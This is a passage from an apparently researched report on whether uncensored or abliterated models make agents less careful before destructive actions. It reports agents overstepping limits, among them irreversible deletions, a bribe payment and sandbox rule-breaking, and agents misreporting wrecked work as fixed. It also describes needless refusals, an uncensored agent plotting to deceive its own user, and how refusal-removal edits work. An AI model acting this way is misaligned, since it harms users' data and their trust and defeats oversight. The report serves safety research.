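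The researcher concludes that abliteration caused collateral damage rather than releasing opinions suppressed in the stock models, because the task contained nothing to censor. I don't think that follows. Safety training can also make a model cautious without making it refuse, and developers have obvious reasons to want caution about investments. In the Swiss court experiment described earlier, abliteration reduced refusals, disclaimers and softened wording. The stock models' more pessimistic forecasts may have reflected caution that the edit removed.

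The researcher objects that lost restraint should have made both variants more confident, whereas Gemma's stated confidence fell. The objection is fair, but the fall was small, and a model could become more optimistic without becoming more confident.

A third possibility is that the models treat "up" as the agreeable answer, like "yes". Son and colleagues found that the component shared by two kinds of refusal favoured "sorry" over "yes" and "sure", so removing it might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to many kinds of questions. The researcher also allows that the shift could reflect general positivity or agreeableness. Asking whether each share will fall could test this, because an optimistic model would answer "no" more often, while a model biased towards "yes" would answer "yes" more often.

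The answer matters for deletions because a tendency to answer "yes" could affect any agent that asks itself whether a folder is safe to delete, while optimism about shares may not affect that decision.

### Two faults in the downloaded files

The pilot's misleading result came from quantization. Its stock and abliterated models were both compressed to four bits, but by different quantizers. Each quantizer alters the weights differently, so the researcher couldn't separate the effects of abliteration from those of compression. For the main experiment, the researcher used uncompressed 16-bit weights and ran both models in each pair with the same software and settings.

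The second fault was in the chat template, a small file that comes with a model and puts the system prompt and messages into the format the model learned in training. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled the system prompt without producing an error message. The researcher found the problem by comparing the final text, token by token, with the logged token counts, then discarded that variant's answers and collected them again with the stock model's template.

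A chat template that garbles the system prompt's rule about confirming deletions could lead an agent to delete things without asking, even if the edit that removed refusals did no harm. Someone who replaces a stock model with an uncensored download may change the weights, the compression and the template at once, so any of the three could be the cause if the agent stops asking for confirmation.

This also makes anecdotes about reckless uncensored agents hard to interpret. A fair test requires using the same compression method and template for both models and checking the text each one receives.

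### Whether one publisher's variants are typical

One publisher, huihui-ai, made both abliterated models in the share experiment, and its exact method isn't public. The results could therefore reflect how huihui-ai modified these models more than the effects of abliteration in general.

*I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, a LessWrong post, tested the prediction that a more careful edit of Qwen3.5-27B would avoid most of the damage in huihui-ai's version. On a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, the stock model scored 58.4%, huihui-ai's variant 51.3% and the careful edit 52.2%, so the careful edit recovered only 0.9 of the 7.1 points lost. It also removed more refusals. Of 39 test prompts, the stock model refused 35, huihui-ai's variant seven and the careful edit none. This is some evidence that careless editing doesn't explain most of the lost truthfulness, but it comes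 from one model, and nobody has made the same comparison for optimism.

Other side effects vary between makers. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a community comparison on Hugging Face, covers 12 abliterated variants of a single model. One variant stayed within 1.1 points of the stock model on every ability test except TruthfulQA, where it lost 3.1. Another lost 22.4 points on a harder version of the MMLU knowledge exam and got stuck in reasoning loops 38% of the time. It also complied with fewer harmful requests than huihui-ai's version did, so removing more refusals doesn't by itself explain the heavy damage.

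Nobody seems to have replicated the share experiment with another maker's variants or on another task. The experiment used one role, in Polish, over 18 weeks when the market mostly rose.

### Knowing the truth and saying something else

The closest thing to supporting evidence is another LessWrong post, *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, which investigates why TruthfulQA scores fall. The study is carefully designed, but it deserves less trust because the site's automatic filter rejected the post under a ban on text that language models wrote or edited.

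After abliteration, a Qwen model represented the truth about as well as before but favoured it less often. A simple classifier, used to check whether the model had lost knowledge, could tell true statements from false ones in its activations with 87.3% accuracy before the edit and 86.7% after it. But the share of questions on which the model rated the true answer above a popular false one fell from 49.9% to 46.3%.

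The gap grew when the models wrote their own answers. In a preregistered test with 790 questions, a second language model had to agree before an answer counted as false:

| Model | Answers with a falsehood, stock (%) | Answers with a falsehood, abliterated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 18.6 | 30.6 |
| Llama 8B | 42.2 | 47.7 |
| Gemma 9B | 31.5 | 30.8 |

Many of Qwen's new falsehoods were invented details in otherwise correct answers. Asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the stock model said the composer was unknown, while the abliterated model confidently named someone. This resembles the invented actress in the steering experiments by Itai and colleagues. An agent that invents details this way might assert that a second copy of the photographs exists when it has never seen one.

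The edit had passed the usual check for side effects, with a KL divergence of 0.034 on harmless prompts, well under the 0.1 limit that Arditi and colleagues used. The check uses only ordinary prompts, so it misses a change that appears on questions with a tempting false answer. Users might not notice such a change in ordinary work either. When Wuhrmann and colleagues abliterated their court model, its translations lost less than a tenth of a point on a five-point quality scale, even though its TruthfulQA score fell.

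Gemma showed no increase in falsehoods, yet a newer Gemma had the larger rise in optimism in the share experiment. The models and edits were different, so these results don't contradict each other, but they don't support the idea that one general loss of caution explains both the falsehoods and the optimism.

### From forecasts to folders

The models in the share experiment had only the evidence in the prompt and no way to check anything, and a wrong decision had no consequences for them. An agent asked to delete a folder can open it first, and whether it does so shows in its actions more than in how many uncertain words it uses.

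Findings differ on how closely models' stated confidence is connected to their actions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models could answer a question or abstain, and wrong answers carried a penalty. The models kept answering even when abstaining was the better choice, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding changed almost nothing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict when models abstained in all four models tested, even after controlling for a better measure of confidence based on the probabilities the models gave their answers.

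Both findings could be right, because a model may abstain more often on questions it calls uncertain and still ignore the consequences of being wrong. That would fit the stock agents that Ji and colleagues tested, which reacted to unclear targets but hardly to danger. A drop in uncertainty words after abliteration is therefore only weak evidence that the agent checks less, though it is a reason to test whether it does.

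Optimism in one task may not carry over to another. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) steered several open-weight models towards risk-taking and tested them on two gambling games. At low steering strengths, the only clear effect was that Qwen became more cautious in the card game. At higher strengths, some models took more risks, but almost always in the other game, where a player pumps up a balloon that may burst. The paper describes these as side effects specific to a model and a task, rather than signs of a general appetite for risk. The balloon results are also weak evidence, because they rest on only about 4% of the probability the model gave to its possible replies. Steering is different from abliteration, but if a deliberate push towards risk doesn't carry over from one gambling game to another, we can't assume that an accidental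 shift in share forecasts would carry over to deletions.

An edited model might also become more likely to agree with the user, which would be dangerous when the user is wrong about what a folder contains. The LessWrong post includes a test for this, but the stock model already scored at the top of the scale, so the test was inconclusive.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether reducing flattery affects refusal. They trained three Qwen models on flattering answers. In some runs, they supplied the internal signal for flattery during training so that the weights would learn less of it. In the largest model, this cut flattery by 62% compared with ordinary training on the same answers, but refusals of harmful requests rose by only about 2%. In the smallest, refusals fell. Flattery and refusal therefore seem largely separate when a user simply makes a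 request.

Flattery and refusal were more closely linked when the user pressed the model to comply. Ordinary training on flattering answers substantially weakened refusals under pressure, and supplying the signal prevented about 95% of that loss in the largest model. Wang and colleagues changed flattery and measured refusal, so their results don't show whether removing refusals makes a model more agreeable.

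Zhao and colleagues' tasks in which the user wrongly says that a folder is empty could help answer that. An abliterated variant that acted on the user's claim without checking it would delete the folder more often than its stock model.

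## What happened when stock and uncensored models ran the same agent tasks

Forecasting share prices requires no tools, so it can't show how an uncensored model behaves as an agent. In May 2026, two researchers published a benchmark that compared stock models with uncensored variants on the same agent tasks. They recorded what each agent did and whether it succeeded. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence so far, although the benchmark didn't measure how often agents ask before deleting something.

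### Thirty security tasks

Each of the 30 tasks gave the agent a folder of code with a known security flaw. Depending on the task, the agent had to locate the flaw, work out whether an attacker could reach it, demonstrate it, check a fix or write a report. A program graded the results by fixed rules. In one task, the flaw was in the function "open_user_file". Stock Gemma read the right file but identified a different function, "read_user_file", as the flawed one, while the uncensored variant identified the right one.

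The experiment compared four matched pairs of models: two sizes of Gemma 4 with uncensored variants, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with abliterated ones. Each model attempted every task five times, for 150 runs per model. Stock Gemma 31B also repeated all 150 runs with a prompt saying the work was authorised, and again with a jailbreak-style prompt meant to stop it from refusing, bringing the total across all models to 1,500. Another 800 runs used coding tasks unrelated to security.

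| Pair | Success, stock (%) | Success, uncensored (%) | Runs with an unsafe action, stock (%) | Runs with an unsafe action, uncensored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 0.0 | Not given | 3.3 |

The uncensored Gemma models succeeded more often, but the loss of refusals can't explain why. Stock Gemma 31B never refused, and neither the authorisation nor the jailbreak prompt improved its results. On standard coding tasks, the uncensored variant also succeeded in 37.5% of runs, while the stock model succeeded in none.

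The stock model probably had a set-up problem, since it would be surprising if a model with 31 billion parameters couldn't do any ordinary coding. In an early version of the harness with strict formatting rules, stock Gemma 31B failed all 50 runs of a ten-task subset, mostly because it kept listing files or wrote malformed tool calls. A more permissive harness eliminated those tool failures, but the stock model still solved none of the ten tasks.

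The model files may also have differed in more than their refusals. For the 26B pair, the paper cites a stock file from Unsloth and an uncensored one from TrevorJS, who made the variant. Both Llama files came from one packager, bartowski, and the abliterated variant did no better than the stock model. This is weak evidence that the source of the files mattered, because the abliterated Qwen also did no better than its stock model, and those two files came from different sources. The possibility is still worth taking seriously, because Fafuła (2026) had to discard early results from the share-price experiment in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* due to mismatched compression and a faulty chat template.

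### What counted as unsafe

This benchmark counted an action as unsafe if it broke the sandbox's rules, such as by leaving the sandbox, reaching outside systems or leaking secrets. Skipping a confirmation didn't count, so an agent could delete a file inside the sandbox without asking and not be marked unsafe, unless the task specifically forbade the deletion. The unsafe rates therefore measure rule-breaking but are little evidence of whether an agent hesitates before acting.

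Only the Gemma 26B pair shows a difference, with no unsafe runs for the stock model and eight out of 150 for the uncensored variant. If the runs were independent and the two models equally likely to break the rules, all eight unsafe runs would come from the variant about 1 time in 280. But each model attempted each task five times, so the eight runs could come from as few as two tasks. In that case they would be more like two independent events than eight, and the chance that both would come from the variant would be about 1 in 4.

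Another possible reason the stock 26B model broke no rules is that it got so little done. The researchers gave each run up to five points for using evidence from the files, such as reading the expected file and naming the right function. The stock model averaged 1.64 points and the variant 4.12. An agent that gets further into a task has more chances to break a rule, so the variant may have been more active rather than more reckless.

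Zero unsafe actions in 150 runs is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each run independently had a 2% chance of an unsafe action, the chance of 150 clean runs in a row would be 0.98^150, or about 5%. That is the usual cutoff for ruling out a rate, so a true rate of around 2% is still compatible with the result. At that rate, an agent doing ten such tasks a day would take an unsafe action about every five days.

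If an agent always behaved the same way on the same task, the 150 runs would amount to only 30 independent observations. The equation would then be (1 − p)^30 = 0.05, giving p ≈ 9.5%. The right figure is probably between 2% and 9.5%, because agents vary from run to run but some tasks are much riskier than others.

When the researchers treated the benchmark's repeated runs as independent, a difference as large as the one in Gemma 31B's success rate had about a 1 in 90,000 chance of arising by luck. That chance rose to about 1 in 40 when they compared whole tasks instead.

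### Agents that break things by being broken

Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B failed in a different way because it could barely use its tools. Tool failure was the main problem in 124 of its 150 runs, compared with 35 for the stock model, and its average evidence score fell from 2.80 to 0.21. It did just as badly on the ordinary coding tasks, so the security theme didn't cause the failures. Abliterated Qwen had no such trouble and used evidence about as well as its stock model.

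The abliterated Llama solved no tasks but still took an unsafe action in five of its 150 runs. The paper doesn't report whether malformed tool calls caused these actions. Most malformed calls do nothing, so a model this badly damaged may be fairly harmless, but some can cause accidents. For example, if an agent tries to delete a folder called "old phone backup" and leaves out the quotation marks around the name, the computer may read it as three separate names and delete another folder called "backup", if there is one.

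Asking for confirmation wouldn't prevent this accident, because the user would approve the deletion the agent described and the agent would then carry out a different one. An error-prone agent can be dangerous even if the edit didn't change its willingness to ask, and a study that only counted confirmation requests would miss that danger.

Tool failures can also hide a loss of caution, since an agent that never issues a valid delete command deletes nothing. If the harness were later changed to repair malformed calls, the number of deletions could jump without any change in the model.

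### An earlier test of harmful tasks

In 2024, before the benchmark, Lermen and colleagues compared stock and abliterated Llama 3.1 agents on 28 harmful tasks, including bribery, blackmail and password theft. The stock models with 8 and 70 billion parameters each completed 18, and the abliterated versions completed 26. When asked about the same tasks in a chat, the stock models refused all 28.

This tested whether agents would do harmful things when told to, not whether they were careful with harmless tasks. The agents also ran 24 harmless tasks, such as looking up facts and finding information in files. After abliteration, the larger model's successes on these fell from 21 to 19 and the smaller one's from 22 to 19, but such small differences could easily be chance. No one recorded whether the agents paused before doing anything permanent. Every agent's system prompt also said it could do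 anything and was "not bound by any rules", which may have made the stock models less hesitant too.

One published example shows how an agent handled an irreversible step. The user told it to offer a senator a bribe in cryptocurrency and to pay if he responded positively. The senator replied that he wanted the money first and would then consider the offer. The agent noted that this was only a conditional acceptance, but wrote that to be "cautious" it would send the initial payment and await further instructions. It then sent 10 ether, which it had no way to get back. The paper doesn't say whether the model was stock or abliterated.

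### Reports of accidents

There seems to be no documented case of an agent with an uncensored model accidentally destroying its owner's data.

The nearest thing to a comparison of both kinds of model on the same task is an incident that ClawdBytes (2026) summarises from a WIRED report. A reporter gave an OpenClaw agent access to his email, browser and credit cards for a week, and asked it to negotiate a better phone deal in a chat with AT&T's customer support. To see what an unrestricted agent would do, he replaced its model with a version of GPT-OSS-120B without guardrails. The agent stopped negotiating and planned to trick the reporter himself with fake emails to get his phone. He ended the chat and switched back to the original model.

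That is alarming, but it wasn't an accident like a careless deletion, and the reporter stopped it before he lost anything. The account also includes no run with stock GPT-OSS-120B, so we can't separate the effect of the missing guardrails from the effect of switching models in the middle of a task.

Agents running stock models have destroyed things too. *Agents of Chaos* studied OpenClaw agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5. It warns that small misunderstandings can grow into irreversible actions once a model has tools. According to The Decoder, when a researcher asked one of the agents to delete a confidential email, it wrecked its own mail client and reported the problem as fixed.

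AI Productivity's *Local LLM Agent on Raspberry Pi Deletes Files With rm -rf* describes a developer who left a much smaller model, a version of Qwen3, running on a Raspberry Pi with permission to run commands without approval. The model deleted a folder of temporary build files while the developer was out. The files were replaceable, and nothing in the story suggests that the model was uncensored.

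Liu and colleagues observed a larger deletion in a simulated environment. The instruction was to archive a copy of one file, then permanently delete every file and folder in the documents directory. Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, did so without asking and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was permanent. The same behavior in an uncensored model would therefore not be enough to show that missing refusals were the cause.

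The lack of reports about uncensored models doesn't mean they cause fewer accidents. WXXI News points out that the companies that release open-weight models don't know how people use the altered versions. Someone who loses a folder at home has no one to report it to and, if they do mention the loss, may not say which variant was running. Journalists who cover uncensored models mostly look for crime, so they are unlikely to report a deleted folder.

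Such accidents could clearly happen. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* reports that the YouTuber has trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B and abliterated it with an automated tool. He designed it to run constantly as an assistant on people's home computers, with access to email and a calendar. The article mentions no accidents. To learn anything from accident reports, researchers would need to know how many people run uncensored agents and how many run stock ones, and for how long.

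### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to have counted how often a stock model and its uncensored variant ask for confirmation before a destructive action. Recent studies have tested many models on when to hold back, but apparently only stock ones. *HERA* (2026), for instance, tested 20 models, without further training, on tasks where the agent should sometimes decline to act.

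This experiment wouldn't be hard to run. It would need harmless tasks that contain a destructive trap, such as a request to free up space on the drive that holds a family's photographs. Each task would also need a version without the trap, in which the photo folder really is a duplicate. An agent that pauses in both versions may just be overcautious or stuck, whereas one that pauses only when the photographs would be lost is judging the situation.

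The agent must be able to discover the trap. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same in two situations, any agent, stock or abliterated, is equally likely to act in both before it asks its first question. If the agent could not find out whether the photographs exist elsewhere, its behaviour would show how eager it is to act in general, but not whether it notices danger.

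The same researchers set up a task where caution about visible warnings couldn't help, because there were none. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop, whose search tool returned only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, 13 agents changed that person's account or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest closed models did so in about a fifth.

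Whether an action can be undone also affects how often agents take it. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents a tool for restoring deleted records, agents that had held back acted more often. The test should therefore use a delete tool whose action is plainly described as permanent.

### Which models to compare

A test would need at least three versions of each model: the stock model, an abliterated copy, and a copy edited the same way but using a random direction instead of the refusal direction. If only the abliterated copy pauses less than the stock model, the refusal direction probably contributes to hesitation. If the randomly edited copy also pauses less, general damage from the editing is more likely to be the cause.

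Removing a random direction may be too small a change to serve as a fair control for a refusal edit. In a residual stream with 2,560 dimensions, a typical vector's component along a random direction is only about 2% of the vector's length, while a refusal edit may remove much more. A fairer control would remove a direction chosen at random from those along which ordinary activations have components about as large as their components along the refusal direction.

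The researchers should make the edited copies themselves from the same stock weights, and use the same compression and chat template for all three versions. They should also check that the abliterated copy refuses less, because Qwen and Gemma refused more after the edit in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. They would need more than one abliterated copy, since Young found that repeating an edit with a different random starting point could change refusal rates by as much as 25 points, and hesitation might vary just as widely. A fourth version, trained further on compliant examples, would be useful because abliteration can't show what that training does.

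Approval steps in the harness should be off, since otherwise the harness would stop the deletion whatever the model did. Many people run agents this way anyway. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. By default, 32 of them (16 of the 25 applications and all 16 developer kits) had no approval step for an ordinary tool call.

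### How to score the runs

The tool log should decide what happened, because agents sometimes claim to have declined after acting. For each run, the researchers would record whether the agent:

- looked inside the folder or searched for another copy
- asked a clarifying question
- named the folder and asked for approval to delete it
- deleted it without asking
- refused, got stuck or wrote a malformed command

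The first item matters because whether an agent looks is closely related to whether it acts. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, when a search included a second matching record only in its count, agents that opened the record rarely acted. About three quarters of the runs in which they didn't open it ended in action. The agents chose whether to look, so this doesn't prove that looking made them stop. But if an abliterated agent deleted more photographs, the log would at least show whether it had stopped looking or had looked and deleted them anyway.

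Zhao and colleagues automatically counted an agent as having asked if it took no action and its last message contained a question mark. This is convenient but crude, because an agent that gave up and wrote "Is there anything else I can help with?" would also count. Having a person read at least a sample of the messages would help catch such errors.

The delete tool also shouldn't have a confirmation setting that the model can switch on by itself. Yao and colleagues tried one in a task where the user asked the model to delete an old note, and the models set it to "true" themselves, which shouldn't count as asking the user.

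### How many runs it would take

Suppose the stock model asks for confirmation in 60% of runs and the edit might reduce this to 45%. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent runs needed for each version of the model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

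where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.45, this gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 170. Other cases need very different numbers:

| Stock model asks (%) | Edited model asks (%) | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 40 |
| 60 | 45 | 170 |
| 60 | 50 | 385 |
| 60 | 55 | 1,530 |
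| 5 | 2.5 | 900 |

Many stock open-weight models are close to the last row, and a study with 170 runs would probably miss even a halving in how often they ask questions. Detecting a halving takes far fewer runs on tasks where the stock model pauses about half the time, and these tasks also leave room for the rate to rise.

The 170 runs have to be independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are correlated. With m attempts per task and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of runs grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5 would triple the requirement to 510 runs, spread over 102 tasks. Giving every version of the model the same tasks recovers some of the lost precision, because a task that makes all the versions pause then affects them equally. The simplest solution is to write 170 different tasks and run each one once.

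Researchers would also need to test at least two model families, because Gemma and Qwen reacted so differently in Joad and colleagues' chat experiments.

A rough version of this test would need very little new work. Zhao and colleagues have released their tasks, prompts and scoring scripts, and huihui-ai has released an abliterated copy of Qwen3.5-27B. The stock model holds back in 49% of runs on the tasks with a counted second record, which is a nearly ideal baseline. With 80 runs per condition, as Zhao and colleagues used, the comparison could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a fall from 49% to about 28%, and even that assumes that five attempts at the same task are independent.

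## Ways to avoid needless refusals and keep the pause before deletion

Until someone runs that comparison, people whose agents refuse harmless work can't know how much caution they would lose by switching to an uncensored variant. They may not need to switch, because several remedies leave the stock model's weights unchanged. Approval steps and backups can limit the damage whichever model is running.

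### Choosing a different stock model

Stock models differ greatly in how often they refuse the same work. As well as abliterating Llama 3.3 70B for the Swiss court, Wuhrmann and colleagues gave five stock open-weight models 5,200 requests to translate or summarise passages from rulings, most of them about sexual offences:

| Stock model | Summaries refused (%) | Translations refused (%) | Summaries with a disclaimer (%) | Translations with a disclaimer (%) |
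|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A court that had trouble with Llama could have switched to Qwen3 and skipped the edit, provided that Qwen3's translations were good enough.

A model that accepts one kind of work may still refuse another. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the newer Qwen 3.5 models answered only 78% to 84% of harmless questions designed to resemble harmful ones. Questions about discrimination and sensitive history caused the most needless refusals, while questions about illegal activities caused few. Ordinary use produces far fewer refusals than such tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from real chats: 2.3% for Beam, 2.7%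 for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of those prompts may have been harmful, so the rates of needless refusal are probably lower still.

Some refusals come from a provider's filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 5, a closed model, on harmless prompts that look harmful. The provider's filter blocked 17.4% of them, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A stock open-weight model on a home computer has no such filter unless the user installs one.

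Users have to check refusals and hesitation separately, because they can't tell from a low refusal rate whether a model will pause before a deletion. GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B both refused some of the court's work. But in Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B nearly always held back when it could see two matching records, while Llama usually acted, so Llama did badly on both counts.

### Explaining the context

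A sentence of context can also help. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried several system prompts on 250 requests that Llama had refused or answered with a disclaimer, and on 250 that it had accepted. A single sentence identifying the court halved the refusal rate. A longer prompt that described the task and explicitly permitted sensitive content mainly reduced disclaimers and reduced refusals only moderately. The researchers ran each prompt only once per request, so the short prompt may not be better. In the security benchmark, a statement of authorisation didn't help stock Gemma, which had refused nothing without it.

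Retrying a refused request sometimes works too. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27% of the variation in refusals and disclaimers to chance, so the same model can refuse a request once and accept it the next time. Retrying in a new conversation is probably best, because earlier refusals made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to refuse.

Telling a model "You are authorised to do anything" might stop it from refusing but also give it a reason not to ask before acting. The person with the backup drive could instead write: "The archive is mine, and I've forgotten which of these passwords I used. Ask me before you delete anything." The first sentence addresses the refusal, and the second asks for a pause. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, an instruction to ask made agents much less likely to act, but nobody seems to have tested the two kinds of sentence together.

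Instructions can also fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 38 of them the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction while shortening a long conversation. So after several hours of clearing a drive, an agent may no longer have the rule about deletions in its context.

### Editing out only the false refusals

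Ideally, an edit would remove only false refusals, but attempts so far have been imprecise. Wuhrmann and colleagues used an automated tool to search for an edit that minimised refusals on 50 court requests that Llama had wrongly refused. The edited model also complied with far more harmful requests. They changed only the prompts used to score the edits, so the tool presumably still derived the refusal direction from its standard harmful and harmless prompts. Hadetskyi and colleagues targeted cybersecurity refusals, but their edits also affected other topics. Neither group measured whether the edited models still paused before acting.

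Further training is more promising in principle because the trainer can reward a model for accepting harmless work and for asking before risky steps. The training by Agarwal and colleagues reduced needless refusals and left the model the option of asking the user, but it needed simulated environments with tools, so few hobbyists will do it themselves.

### Letting one model write and another act

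A user could also give tools only to a stock model and have the uncensored variant just write text. This suits people whose requests for text get refused, such as novelists or court translators. It wouldn't help the person with the backup drive, because the stock model would still have to try the passwords.

This arrangement seems not to have been tested in any published work. Its main weakness is that the stock model takes the variant's text as input. Abliterated Qwen made up details in its answers, and if the variant similarly reports a second copy of the photographs that doesn't exist, the stock model may rely on that report and delete the only copy.

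Some evidence suggests that text from others can mislead an agent this way. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as simulations for the ROGUE-AI project and ran five stock models on them. For 208 sessions that ended in harm, they returned to the first harmful step and had the model choose again with one thing changed. In 21 sessions, removing text by a third party who wasn't an attacker at least halved the rate of harm. The stock model should therefore save the variant's text as a document and check any claims about files for itself.

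### Where an approval step fires and where it misses

Unlike the remedies so far, an approval step in the harness doesn't depend on how the model behaves. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which the harness blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and holds the rest until the user decides. The harness sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it.

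Suppose the agent that is freeing up disk space tries to delete "old_phone" with an ordinary delete command. The harness recognises the command and asks the user, and it does so whether the model is stock or uncensored. But the photographs could still disappear in other ways:

- The agent writes a clean-up script and runs it. The prompt may show only the script's name, and a user who has allowed all Python scripts sees no prompt at all.
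- The agent uses a command that isn't on the harness's list of dangerous ones.
- The agent overwrites the photographs instead of deleting them.
- The user rejects the deletion, and the agent looks for another way to free up space. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a denial.

Harnesses commonly judge a command by its text and miss its effect, as happened in 52 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The researchers also gave agents 11 routine jobs with hidden side effects, such as a clean-up script that also deleted documentation and backup files. Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 of them. Codex asked for approval every time, but its prompts showed the command without the hidden effects. In ROGUE-AI, where no approval step was active, a clean-up script that reached into the user's home directory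 caused harm in all 30 runs with GPT-5.6-luna.

An accurate prompt may also lack what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, "Delete old_phone (180 GB)?" doesn't show whether another copy exists. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most real prompts are even less helpful and show a raw command on a single line.

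An approval prompt would probably not have prevented one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, even with an attentive user. The files in a folder were only placeholders for documents stored online, and the agent copied the placeholders elsewhere and then deleted the originals. Codex and Claude Code, both running without approvals, did this in all three of their runs. If asked for permission to delete a folder that had apparently just been copied, most people would have said yes.

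The harness can also warn the model. On tasks where the five models usually caused harm, Wang and colleagues added a note naming the danger and its consequence after each tool output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models in at most 62%, compared with 85% to 98% before. A note of the same length about something else made little difference. But the researchers already knew the danger when they wrote each note, whereas a home harness would have to discover that the photographs had no other copy.

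### What confirmation costs

ROGUE-AI also tested confirmation by a simulated user who approved only actions that the task called for. None of the five models caused harm in any of their 27 sessions. This is a strong result, but 27 sessions without harm are still compatible with a true harm rate of around 10%. Real users are also less attentive than the simulated one.

The cost is harder to pin down. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 94 of 234 with no defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that it waited at the confirmation step, or that the simulated user declined something the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it:

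| Model | Completed with no defence (%) | Completed with confirmation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 57 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57 | 81 |

The tasks with confirmation were probably easier, since the two columns cover different mixes of tasks and confirmation is unlikely to have made four models better at their work. If so, confirmation hurt GPT-5.6-luna's performance more than the table suggests, and it may have hurt the other models' performance too. But with only 27 sessions, GPT-5.6-luna's drop could be chance. It would be wrong to quote 7 of 27 as the general effect of confirmation.

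Requests for approval also interrupt users. On 112 simple file tasks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the average number of user interventions per task ranged from 0.4 in Codex to 2.2 in Gemini's harness. Codex asked less often because it runs commands in a restricted area first and asks only when a command needs access outside that area.

### Users who approve without reading

An approval step only helps if the user reads the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. To find out how many of these approvals are careless, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

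Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative, and the testers weren't working on their own computers. People would probably look harder at a command that threatened their own photographs. But independent evidence also shows that careless approval is common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% did. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which might affect how many problems they hear about.

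Fewer and better permission prompts might help. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because plans contain more to object to, but a user still seems more likely to notice "delete old_phone, which holds 4,000 photographs" in a plan than in the fiftieth permission request.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model review each risky action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, the reviewing model usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review when the stakes are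 high.

This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic found that it performed worse when given those too. Nothing in its input would show that "old_phone" contained photographs, but it might block the deletion anyway because the user had asked only for more space. A stock model could review an uncensored agent's tool calls in the same way, though there seem to be no published tests of that combination.

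### Backups and undo

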